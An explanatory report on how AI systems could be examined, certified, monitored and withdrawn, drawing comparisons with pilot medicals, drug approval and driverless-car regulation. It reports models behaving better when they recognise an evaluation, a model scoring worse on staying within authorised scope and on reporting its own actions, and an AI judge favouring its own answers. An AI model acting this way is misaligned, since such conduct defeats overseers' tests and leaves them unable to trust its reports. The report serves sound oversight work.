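If the assessor is only 80% confident that B is no worse than A, B needs more testing than A did, because the engineers' 90% confidence applied to A. A cautious assessor counts the remaining 20% as the chance that A is excellent and B is not, and more miles by A cannot remove that doubt. Zhao and colleagues show that beyond a certain point, a longer clean record for A even increases the testing that B needs.

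The result depends heavily on a number that is hard to measure. An assessor might defend 99% if the update only corrects a spelling mistake. The measurements by Yu and colleagues make a figure that high hard to justify after a complete change of model, although they concern search results, not road safety.

A newer calculation shows that evidence from before a change can still count, but for much less than new evidence. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) considered an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. They were 90% confident that summer was no more dangerous, and at that confidence 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replaced about 120 summer ones. The paper leaves software updates to future work, so it gives no basis for applying that ratio to them.

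### A claim with an expiry date

A certificate that says only "passed" hides all these assumptions. deVadoss proposes replacing it with a conformance claim, a statement of how often a particular configuration fails, for what kind of work, and for how long the evidence holds. For the dosing assistant, it might read as follows:

- The claim covers the configuration with this digest and no other.
- The hospital's requests will consist of 60% adults, 39% older children and 1% infants.
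- On that mix, the assistant suggests a dangerous dose in less than 1% of requests, at 97.5% confidence.
- The claim expires after 10,000 requests.
- If it expires, the configuration changes or monitoring raises an alarm, doctors calculate doses by hand.

The numbers are invented, but the parts come from deVadoss's definition. The expiry works much like the date on a medical certificate, except that it can be set in uses instead of months, in which case a busy hospital would have to renew sooner than a quiet one.

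Monitoring would cover the time between examinations. In a simulation by deVadoss, the monitor detected a jump in a system's failure rate from 2% to 20% after an average of 55 tasks. When the rate rose only to 8%, the monitor detected the change within 1,000 tasks in just 45% of runs. Monitoring would therefore reveal a serious deterioration quickly, but a fourfold increase in errors could easily go undetected until the next examination. Someone also has to establish whether each answer was wrong, which in medicine may take weeks.

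### Paying for repeated tests

Repeated tests give an unacceptable system more chances to pass. If a supplier updates every month, and each test has a 5% chance of passing a system that fails exactly as often as the limit, the chance that such a system passes at least one of twelve independent tests is

1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46

or 46%. The examiner therefore needs an error budget, a rule for how much risk of a wrong approval to accept over the whole series of tests. deVadoss's simulation of 24 rounds of certification, described earlier, compared three such rules. The first, which permits the same error in every test, puts no limit on the total.

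The second approach halves the permitted error each time, so the total can never exceed the original 5%. With a fixed number of cases, the test soon becomes almost impossible to pass. In deVadoss's simulation, which used 400 cases and a 5% limit on the failure rate, a version could fail 11 cases in the first round and still pass. By the 24th round, it had to pass every case. A version with an acceptable failure rate of 2% would then pass about once in 3,000 attempts.

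The third, called alpha-investing, gives the examiner a budget of permitted error that changes with each result. Suppose the budget starts at 0.05 and the examiner stakes half of it on a test. The budget drops to 0.025 if the version fails and rises to 0.10 if it passes, so the next test after a pass can be more lenient. A supplier could exploit this by building up the budget with safe, trivial updates and using it on a risky one.

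All of deVadoss's evidence comes from simulating failures with assumed probabilities. He tested no real AI system, so the results show how the schedules behave under those assumptions but don't measure how often real updates are unsafe.

Halving the permitted error also looks worse in the simulation than it needs to, because the number of cases stayed at 400. An examiner could reduce the problem by adding cases. The failure-free test for a 1% limit starts at 299 cases, and each halving adds only 69. Giving good versions a fair chance of passing would take still more, but for software that may be practical.

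Drug researchers use the term "bio-creep" for a gradual decline through a series of approvals, each of which looks acceptable. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated updates to medical software and found that bio-creep occurred regularly under rules that set no limit on the overall error rate. Rules with such a limit controlled it and still approved most useful changes. However, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the guarantees of these rules hold only if the data keep the same distribution over the whole period, which isn't the case at a hospital whose patients change from year to year.

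### Why a pilot's examination can be short

Pilots receive medical certificates without first being observed for 3 million hours. By the formula, it would take 299 years without an incident to show through observation alone that one pilot's yearly risk of incapacitation is below 1%.

A medical examination can be short because the doctor relies on evidence from other people. Human hearts work in much the same way, so a blood pressure reading or an ECG means roughly the same in a pilot as in the thousands of patients researchers have followed for years. The British rate of 0.25% came from observing more than 16,000 pilots for one year.

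AI examiners have no quick measurement, like blood pressure, that reliably predicts how often a new version will fail at a hospital's particular task. Evidence about other models may not help much either, since updates can change different models' strengths and weaknesses differently. In Cacioli's tests, Llama and Qwen changed on almost entirely different questions.

An examiner can also test thousands of identical copies of a software system at once. Cacioli put 80,000 questions to four small models using a single graphics card. If a dosing case takes one minute, 1,000 copies can finish 30,000 cases in half an hour. The result applies to every copy of that configuration, whereas a doctor has to examine each pilot separately.

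Checking whether the answers are right is often the slow part of re-testing. If a pharmacist needs two minutes to check the dose in each answer, 30,000 answers take 1,000 hours, and the pharmacist has to start again after the next update unless a computer can do the marking.

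## Why a passed test may not predict behaviour in use

An ECG, or heart trace, is useful in a pilot's medical because researchers know what later happened to other people with similar traces. *Routine Electrocardiogram Screening and Cardiovascular Disease Events in Adults* (Yagi, Mori and colleagues, 2024) followed 3.7 million working-age Japanese adults for a median of 5.5 years after a routine health check. None had known cardiovascular disease at the start.

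| Heart trace | Deaths or cardiovascular hospital admissions per 10,000 people a year | Risk compared with a normal trace, adjusted for age, blood pressure and other factors |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93 | 1 |
| One minor abnormality | 129 | 1.19 |
| Two or more minor abnormalities | 160 | 1.37 |
| Major abnormality | 266 | 1.96 |

The trace is only a modest predictor. About 70% of the deaths and admissions occurred among people with a normal trace, because most people had one. But a doctor at least knows how much weight to give an abnormal trace. The trace has predictive validity, meaning that its result predicts the later outcome it is meant to predict.

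### The missing follow-up study

The equivalent for AI would be a study that recorded many systems' test scores before release and their rates of harmful errors in use. A regulator could then set the pass mark at the score above which harm was acceptably rare. Each system would count once, like each person in Japan, however many questions it had answered. There are far fewer AI systems than people, and suppliers may replace a system before anyone has counted its errors.

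Developers mostly rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) compares them to psychological and educational tests, where examiners must justify each conclusion they draw from a score. In machine learning, the usual conclusion is that a model will do about as well on new cases drawn at random from the same source. A hospital needs to know whether a model that does well on exam questions will also do well with patients, which takes separate evidence.

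Evidence that AI test scores predict behaviour in use is scarce. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) reviewed 56 medical benchmarks and found that 45% did not address whether scores correlate with clinical performance. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) concludes that developers rarely check benchmarks against the real-world outcomes they are assumed to represent.

### From exam questions to patients

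The largest gap so far comes from a randomised study of 1,298 people in Britain. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave participants written medical cases and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three AI models, and a control group used whatever they normally would, usually a web search.

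Given the full case, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. Scores on licensing-exam questions about the same conditions hardly predicted how well users did. In several instances, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. Replacing the participants with AI-simulated patients didn't help either, because simulated patients and real people got different cases right.

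Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used the study's data to trace where the accuracy went:

1. With complete cases written by doctors, the models scored 95%.
2. With a single message in a patient's own words, they scored 83%.
3. With a conversation instead of a single message, they scored 64%.
4. When real users gave the final answer, accuracy was 34%.

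A better test could include the patients' wording and the conversation, which account for 31 points of the loss. The other 30 points depend on what people do with the advice. Only a study with real users can measure them, so a certificate based on testing the model alone would leave out about half the loss.

The models in that study date from 2024, and the participants were acting out cases, not worrying about their own symptoms. Newer models still have a related weakness. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues) tested three current models in July 2026 on four cases that opened with a vague complaint. In nine of the twelve runs, the first reply included self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions.

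A short general instruction in the system prompt reduced that to none. Even with it, only one of the three models began by asking a vomiting patient about chronic illness or medicines, although the patient had diabetes and had skipped insulin. The problem was smallest when the patient opened with "chest hurt", which prompted emergency warnings from all three models, so a test made up of alarming complaints would have largely missed the problem. Four cases are too few to give a failure rate, and one of the models was OpenAI's "chat-latest", so the result can't be tied to a fixed version.

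Results are more encouraging but still mixed when professionals use the AI. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studied a tool built into the patient records of a clinic network in Nairobi. Clinicians with access to it made fewer diagnostic and treatment errors, according to *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025). Several of the Nairobi study's authors are affiliated with the network. In another study, which Raman and colleagues summarise, health workers rated AI-assisted notes more highly, but the AI did not help them choose which patients to test for conditions such as malaria.

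Benchmarks can sometimes identify the better product, but a regulator cannot tell from a ranking whether that product is good enough. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 doctors compared four AI systems' answers to 620 real questions from physicians. The specialised tool OpenEvidence came first both on these and on questions from a standard benchmark, though its lead in accuracy was smaller on the benchmark. OpenEvidence supplied the real questions and sent out the surveys.

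### From a driving benchmark to a junction

Driving research has the same problem. The popular benchmark NAVSIM shows a driving model a moment from a recorded human drive and scores its plan for the next four seconds, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead lets models drive continuously through 269 turns in three simulators reconstructed from real roads.

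Four models that succeeded on 86% to 95% of turns in NAVSIM passed only 9% to 68% in the simulators, even though the rule there was more lenient. Recorded human drives passed 88% to 100%. Small errors at the junction were part of the reason the models did worse. Rotating the car by four degrees as it entered the junction made models fail about a fifth to a third of the turns they otherwise passed.

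Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*. Across eight systems, the ranking by NAVSIM score closely matched the ranking in another continuous simulator, with a correlation of 0.90. An older measure, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path, did not correlate significantly with the simulator results.

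The two findings are compatible, because a test can rank systems correctly while overstating what all of them can do. But NAVSIM's collision score alone, which a regulator would care about most, had a correlation of only 0.45, partly because all eight systems scored almost the same on it. Rankings can also depend on the simulator. One model in *LaWanle* passed 68% of turns in one simulator and 9% in another.

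Both studies compare one artificial test with another. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to real roads in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. They built simulated traffic in which human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan. They then tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, which passed 6 of 14 exercises modelled on a licence test and crashed about 1,000 times as often as a human in the simulated traffic.

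That is consistent with a failed driving test predicting crashes, but one system isn't enough to establish a relationship. The match with Michigan's figures is also for simulated humans, so it doesn't show that the software would crash equally often on a real road.

### Easy cases after hard ones

A human driving test can be short because human abilities tend to be correlated. An examiner who sees someone handle a busy roundabout can reasonably assume they can also manage an ordinary right-angle turn. The driving models show that this assumption is unsafe for AI.

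Medical models have similar gaps. In Bean and colleagues' study, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The AI correctly advised one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. An examiner who tried only the first wording would have recorded a pass. People who test AI systems therefore need to include easy cases and repeat them with small variations, even where someone examining a human would consider this a waste of time.

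### Memorised questions and convenient ones

A driver who has memorised the eye chart can pass an eye test without being able to read it. An AI benchmark has the same weakness if its questions were in the model's training data, a problem called contamination. For example, a model that had memorised the answers to half the questions in an exam and could answer 80% of the rest would score 90%, but its accuracy on new questions would be 80%.

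Outsiders can rarely rule out that a model was trained on the test questions. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* checked for such contamination by comparing exam dates with the models' training periods, and found no evidence of a large effect. It could not exclude indirect exposure, for instance through paraphrased questions in study materials, because most developers don't disclose their training data. An update may also add last year's exam to the training data, so an examiner would need new questions for each re-examination.

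Developers can also fit a system to a test without training on its questions, by keeping the versions that score best. For each of five models in *LaWanle*, the developer had trained the model on one of three benchmarks or reported results on it. The models passed an average of 64% of turns on that benchmark and 36% on the other two, although this comparison can't separate the effects of selection and training.

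Even a test with new questions can mislead if its mix of patients differs from the mix in use. Suppose the dosing assistant fails on 2% of adults and 10% of children, and the limit is 5%. In a test with 90% adults, the expected failure rate is 2.8%, so the assistant would comfortably pass. In a hospital where half the patients are children, the rate is 6%, which is above the limit.

A supplier that chooses the mix of test cases has an incentive to favour easy ones. In simulations by deVadoss, favouring easy cases raised the average chance of approval from about 2% to 48%. He proposes comparing the declared mix with real traffic later and charging the supplier for the difference. With a high enough charge, the rate of wrong approvals fell to roughly what it would be if every supplier were honest.

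### The same system in a changed hospital

A test result that was accurate on the day can also become outdated. Suppose the assistant starts in a hospital where 20% of patients are children, so it fails on 3.6% of requests and is correctly certified. Two years later, after a nearby children's ward has closed, half the patients are children. The failure rate is now 6%, though nobody has changed the system.

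Medical knowledge changes too. *OpenMedEval*, a benchmark of 172 open models, notes that a model trained on older data may not reflect current guidelines, and calls for regular re-evaluation. If a guideline halves the recommended dose of a drug, an assistant that keeps suggesting the old dose will still be marked correct under the old answer key.

This is the best argument for an expiry date on AI certificates, because a rule triggered by updates would never apply here. Routine monitoring may also miss the problem if it tracks the wrong measure. Bajaj cites a system whose accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five checks while the variety of its answers fell to less than a sixth of what it had been. A periodic examination would therefore have to cover more than the figures the hospital already monitors.

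### Best behaviour

Some AI models can tell when they are being tested and behave differently as a result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 report by Anthropic in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. It is unclear how much this distorts ordinary tests. Another 2026 study cited in the paper found that models' statements that they are being tested have little effect on their behaviour.

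People also behave better when they are being examined. A learner driver checks the mirrors more often with an examiner in the passenger seat, and may stop doing so a month later. The test still shows that the learner knows how to drive safely. A passed AI test also shows that the system can do the task, but it is weaker evidence that the system will do so in use. Medical measurements are harder to influence, since trying harder cannot correct an abnormal heart trace, though pilots can conceal symptoms. If an AI system behaves better during a test, the result could also mislead the examiner about every copy of that system.

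### The sealed audit

An examiner can avoid this problem by judging real work without revealing in advance which cases count. deVadoss calls this a sealed audit. For the dosing assistant, it could work as follows:

1. Before the audit starts, the auditor randomly picks 400 of the hospital's next 100,000 requests by their position in the queue, such as the 73rd and the 518th.
2. The auditor computes a hash from the list and a secret random number, and publishes only the hash. This fixes the list without revealing it.
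3. The assistant answers all 100,000 requests as usual.
4. Independent judges decide whether it handled the 400 selected cases correctly.
5. The auditor publishes the list and the secret number, so that anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the auditor didn't swap any cases.

The selected requests are ordinary requests, and the assistant can't treat them differently because nothing in its input distinguishes them from the others. Apart from chance, it should fail on them as often as on the rest. The requests are also new and reflect the hospital's current mix of patients, which removes most of the other problems with benchmarks.

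In a separate test, by contrast, the apparent failure rate is

p × (1 − d × e)

where p is the real failure rate, d is the share of test cases that the system recognises, and e is the share of its failures that it avoids when it recognises one. deVadoss simulated a system with a real failure rate of 6%, just above the 5% limit, that avoids 60% of its failures in recognised cases. If it recognises every test case, it appears to fail only 2.4% of the time.

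| Type of audit (400 cases) | Chance of wrongly approving the system |
|---|---|
| Separate test, system recognises every case | 74% |
| Separate test, system recognises half the cases | 9% |
| Sealed audit | 0.2% |

deVadoss also proposes using the same 400 cases to score whoever approved the system, by comparing the failure rate they predicted with the one the audit found. Examiners would then have a reason to predict performance in use, not performance in tests.

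The main cost is judging real cases, which have no answer key and often divide experts. In Feng and colleagues' study, doctors who compared the same two answers agreed roughly three quarters of the time. AI judges would be cheaper, but they matched the doctors' ranking only for first place, and one of them, GPT-5.5, tended to favour its own answers.

The judges must also be independent, because a supplier that controlled the verdicts could undo the benefit of random selection. They must work without alerting the system to which cases are being judged. For example, if a nurse ordered an extra blood test for each selected patient before the assistant answered, the order would reveal which patients had been selected.

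A sealed audit also finds a fault only after it has affected patients. At a failure rate of 6%, the assistant would mishandle about 6,000 of the 100,000 requests by the end. An ordinary test before release is therefore still needed to catch the worst systems. The auditor could then draw the 400 cases from the first 2,000 requests, which would limit the failures to about 120, but a few days of requests in June may not be representative of the patients who arrive in January.

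## Who examines an AI system, and what happens when approval is withdrawn

Examining an AI system requires someone to run the examination and someone with the power to act if the system fails it. For pilots, these are an approved doctor and the licensing authority. Four kinds of organisation could examine AI systems, and each already does some of this work.

| Examiner | What it can see | Who pays | Who checks the examiner | Where it does this now |
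|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, training data, all internal tests | The developer | Usually nobody outside | Release decisions at AI companies |
| Organisation that uses the system | Its own cases, prompts and staff, but not the weights | The user | Its ordinary regulators, rarely for AI | Hospitals that review AI tools before adopting them |
| Private body | Whatever the developer shows it | Often the developer, sometimes donors | A national authority, if the law requires approval | EU product approval; voluntary reviews of AI companies |
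| Government agency | Whatever the law lets it demand | Taxpayers and industry fees | Legislators and courts | Medical devices and aircraft |

### The developer and the user

An AI developer has the best access to its own product and the strongest reason to pass it, but it can still fail one. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that on 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to add to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex the following month. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, which covered staying within its authorised scope and reporting the actions it had taken.

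OpenAI gave up a product launch, so its tests evidently have some influence on its decisions. But one refusal doesn't show how often the company passes a model it should have failed, and in 2025 its tests passed the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI with taking its duty seriously but argues that a private company should not make such decisions. OpenAI seems to have made this one alone, and it could presumably have chosen to launch.

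A hospital can test the complete system with the hospital's own prompt, tools, patients and doctors, which the developer can't do. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said in October 2026 that better software around a weaker model could even let it beat a stronger one (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

Few hospitals could carry out the whole examination, though. They cannot inspect the weights or filters, and many would struggle to find 30,000 cases and a pharmacist to mark them. A central examiner could test the shared model for all of them and leave each hospital to test its own additions.

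### Private examiners

In the EU, the manufacturer of a medical device chooses and pays the notified body that assesses it, much as a British diver chooses and pays the examining doctor. A national authority supervises the notified body.

Outside examination of the most capable general models is newer and mostly voluntary. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. He cited the supervisors who work inside some banks as a precedent. By mid-October six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, were working in Anthropic's offices. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. Anthropic can, however, make METR redact sensitive information in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what falls into them.

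METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that evidence had been redacted, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Pilots' medical records are private too, but the aviation authority can read them and overrule the examiner.

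In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside.

The social ties have not stopped METR from criticizing Anthropic publicly. In May 2026, METR reviewed one section of an Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the small sample and the framing of a survey (METR, 2026). But this finding had no legal effect, whereas a pilot must stop flying when a doctor finds them unfit.

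Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally. The operational condition is slightly at odds with a team using Anthropic's equipment in Anthropic's offices. AEF-1 is also a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, but METR's own staff helped to write it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

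In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) suggests that AI companies could pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator relies on one client. It also warns of "evaluator shopping", in which a company looks for the least demanding evaluator. As a remedy, government agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. Random assignment would be stricter than the rules for divers, who may pick any approved doctor.

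These arrangements mostly concern catastrophic risks. The four risks in the June framework are biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could worsen the other three. An evaluator licensed under it would have no reason to check whether a dosing assistant is safe for infants.

### Government examiners, and the incumbents' advantage

A government agency can demand access by law and doesn't have to please a client, but it is usually short of staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposal that would require CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, to evaluate leading models before release. The centre could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline, so an understaffed centre would in effect pass everything. The institute also argues that because there are only about five leading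 developers, a government-run assessment might be quicker and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. That argument doesn't extend to companies that sell AI tools to hospitals, because there are many of them.

In November 2026 Amodei proposed making outside examination compulsory. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside the laboratories. The law would also limit the speed of development. Amodei had acknowledged in September that Anthropic drew accusations of regulatory capture for advocating regulation, meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are meant to restrain.

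The suspicion has some basis. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wrote that when Amodei asked everyone to slow down in his September essay, Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A speed limit tends to keep companies in their current order. Compliance also costs a large company a smaller share of its revenue than it costs a small one.

Exempting small companies removes part of the problem. Anthropic's June framework would cover only developers that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up would have no new duties until it met those thresholds, but would then take them all on at once. The objection seems strongest against letting the leading companies design the test or choose the examiner. It is weaker against having an outside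 examiner, because without one the same companies examine themselves.

### When the supplier makes the change

An outside examiner doesn't solve the problem of one company holding the approval while another changes the model. Nannini and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act treats an AI agent separately from the model it is built on when that model comes from another company. The model's provider, the agent's provider and the organisation that uses the agent each have different duties. A hospital using such an agent may have no direct contract with the only company that knows the model's weights have changed.

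The simplest remedy is a contract in which the supplier promises notice, say 30 days before any change. The contract can name the changes that matter to a dosing assistant. But only the parties can enforce it, and a small customer has little power to negotiate. The hospital learns nothing unless every company in the chain passes the message on. If the supplier breaks the promise, the customer may get compensation only after patients have received the wrong doses.

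With a pinned version, the customer decides when to switch, so it doesn't have to rely on anyone reading a notice. The version's end date acts as an expiry date for the approval, but the supplier sets it for commercial reasons. Suppose a supplier retires each version after 12 months and a full examination takes four months. A hospital that starts examining a version on the day of release can use it for eight months, and must start examining the next version halfway through that time. If the supplier retired versions after six months, the hospital would get only two months' use from each four-month examination.

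With a legal duty to notify, even customers with no bargaining power would be told of changes, as would the regulator. Lawmakers would have to specify which changes require notice. Anthropic's June framework would require a new public report when a model becomes materially more capable in one of the four catastrophic risk areas, or when the company releases it with materially weaker safeguards against one of those risks. A new model that was worse at infant doses would require no report. Under a broad duty, however, hospitals would receive notices about every trivial edit.

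Pinning is the most useful of the three for a hospital, because it prevents the most common kind of unexpected change rather than just giving notice of it. It doesn't cover filters and serving software, so a legal duty is still needed for those. Neither measure covers accidents the supplier doesn't know about, such as Anthropic's misrouted requests in 2025, so someone still has to monitor the system.

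### Grounding a whole type

An airline can assign another captain when one fails a medical, without passengers noticing, but when a regulator withdraws approval from an AI model, every hospital that uses it loses it at once, along with any backup that runs on the same weights.

The nearest precedent for withdrawing an AI system's approval is the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX. After the second crash, on 10 March 2019, China grounded the aircraft the next day and the European Union the day after that. The US regulator followed on 13 March, one day after saying it had no basis for doing so. Nearly 400 aircraft stood idle, and the US grounding lasted 20 months. Airlines cancelled flights and kept older aircraft in service, which they could do because the MAX was a small part of the world's fleet. Hospitals would have far less to fall back on if most of them rented the same language model and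 it lost its approval.

A grounding can also be narrower. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the US regulator grounded the 171 aircraft with that kind of panel. Each could fly again once it had passed an inspection. With configuration digests, a regulator could likewise withdraw approval only from systems that combine a certain model with a certain tool. But inspecting each copy would be pointless because identical copies would all pass or all fail.

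Regulators would need the power to act quickly. Under Anthropic's June framework, an agency could fine a developer, forbid it to release further models until it corrects a violation, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court first, or let it act only on listed violations rather than on its own view of the risk. Those limits might prevent an agency from acting before the cause of an accident is known, as aviation authorities did when they grounded the MAX after its second crash. The framework does allow temporary emergency orders, which would lapse unless a court upheld them.

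deVadoss suggests that cloud platforms, app stores, payment companies and insurers could do the enforcing, by refusing to serve a system without a valid approval. A cloud platform could block a system as soon as its digest stopped matching. Some of these platforms also develop AI models, though, and deVadoss leaves open who would supervise them.

### Staged release and rollback

Software can be restored to an earlier version, unlike a pilot's brain after a stroke. A supplier can also try a new version on a few users first.

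Suppose the dosing assistant handles 100,000 requests a day across all hospitals, and an update doubles the rate of dangerous doses from 1% to 2%. If everyone gets the update at once, it causes 1,000 extra dangerous doses on the first day. If only 1% of requests, or 1,000 a day, go to the new version, they produce about 20 dangerous doses instead of the usual ten. At the old rate, 20 or more would occur by chance on only about one day in 300, so the supplier has good reason to stop the rollout, provided someone has checked the doses.

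Staging works less well for rare failures. If the update raised the failure rate from one to two in 10,000, collecting the same evidence would take 100 days. Patients in the first group also take on the risk of testing the update for everyone else, usually without knowing it.

Rollback can fail for several reasons:

- The old version may lack a security fix. Restoring it reopens a hole that attackers have since read about. Suppliers can reduce this risk by releasing security fixes separately from new weights, so that either can be reversed alone.
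- The supplier may have retired the old version, or given its computers to the new one. A regulator could require suppliers to keep the last approved version available for some months.
- The hospital may have rewritten its prompts and tools to suit the new version, in which case going back creates a combination that nobody has tested.
- The faulty update may break the means of repair. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world and withdrew it after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Many could not start up to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

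### When withdrawal does more harm than good

If rollback isn't possible, the hospital needs a fallback, such as doctors calculating doses by hand. deVadoss gives the condition under which switching to it is worthwhile:

f < p₁ − p_f

Here p₁ is the failure rate of the deteriorated system, p_f is the failure rate of the fallback, and f is the fallback's extra cost per task as a fraction of the cost of one failure.

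For example, suppose the assistant now suggests a dangerous dose in 2% of requests, while doctors working by hand make that mistake in 1%. Withdrawal then prevents one dangerous dose per 100 requests. If the hospital puts the cost of a dangerous dose at £5,000, withdrawal is worth £50 per request. Ten minutes of a doctor's time might cost £15, so the hospital should withdraw the assistant. But if the slower work also delays treatment, at an average cost of £60, withdrawal costs £75 per request and the hospital should keep the faulty assistant for now. If doctors made the mistake in 3% of cases, withdrawal would lead to more dangerous doses and do harm even if their time were free.

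A regulator who looks only at accident statistics would miss this trade-off, because those statistics count only failures. When deVadoss simulated a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 8%, switching to the fallback after the monitor raised an alarm reduced the average number of failures over 2,000 tasks from 100 to 84. But when each task handled by the fallback was counted as a loss of 0.08 of a failure, the total loss rose slightly, from 100.2 to 102.5.

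The condition also assumes that the burden of the fallback is the same however many people need it. A hospital with 1,000 dose requests a day, at ten minutes each, needs 167 extra hours of work a day, or about 21 shifts. One hospital might find the staff for a week, but if 50 hospitals lose the assistant on the same day, they need more than 1,000 extra people, and tired doctors make more mistakes. A regulator should therefore use the burden of a general withdrawal, which may be much greater than that of a withdrawal at one hospital.

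A restriction can be much less disruptive than a full withdrawal, as when a diver is limited to shallow water. If the new fault affects only infants, who account for 1% of requests, the hospital could calculate their doses by hand in under two hours a day and keep using the assistant for everyone else.

### Who stands down

Pilots must ground themselves when they have reason to know they are unfit, but AI systems are poorly suited to this duty. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor at reporting its own actions, and a system that misreports what it did can't be trusted to report that it is unfit. Even a medical system that reports accurately rarely receives information about what happened to the patient, and a model with new weights has no memory of how the old one behaved.

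The duty must therefore fall on the people around the system. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, an organisation using a system will have to suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk (Article 26). A provider will have to correct, disable or recall its system if it has reason to think the system breaks the rules (Article 20). Developers will often learn of problems first, because they receive complaints from every customer, while each hospital sees only its own cases.

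"Reason to know" is hard to apply to complaints that look random, as those about Claude Code did at first. A numerical limit, like the one for divers with asthma, would leave less to judgement. For instance, the hospital's software could switch to hand calculation if more than three of the last 200 checked doses were dangerous. An assistant whose true rate of dangerous doses was 0.5% would exceed that limit in about 2% of batches of 200, and one with a rate of 3% would exceed it in about 85%.

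A limit like this also makes it easier to hold someone responsible. deVadoss argues that if the approval names the alarm and the expiry date, anyone who keeps the system running after the alarm goes off or the date passes has broken a specific duty. An injured patient would then not have to persuade a US court that the hospital had been unreasonable.

An engineer at an AI company who discovers that an update has broken something may not have the power to stop the system. The doctors who treated the Germanwings copilot were in a similar position, and none of them alerted the aviation authorities. Anthropic's June framework would require anonymous channels for employees to report safety concerns and would forbid retaliation against them.

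## Automated driving, where the driver is software

Driverless cars are the closest real test of the comparison with human operators, because their software does a job that a person would need a licence to do. Yet regulators rarely examine that software as they would a learner driver. They approve the vehicle, the company or the area where it operates, and mostly let manufacturers judge their own updates.

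### Who approves the driver

Europe, Japan and many other countries use type approval, in which an authority checks a sample vehicle and the maker may then sell identical copies. Under a 1958 UN agreement, countries that apply the same regulation accept each other's approvals. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that writes these regulations adopted Regulation 185, its first for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes two main requirements. The maker needs a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and a safety management system, which is a set of company-wide procedures for keeping it safe.

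Regulation 185 isn't in force yet, despite headlines such as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to member countries on 30 July, and more than a fifth of them would have to object within six months to stop it. The earliest it can take effect is therefore late January 2027.

A companion text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is also meant for countries outside the 1958 agreement, including the United States, Canada and China. It requires tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads, plus monitoring after release, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Each country still has to write the regulation into national law. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith expect Canada to update its standards in the coming years (*First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

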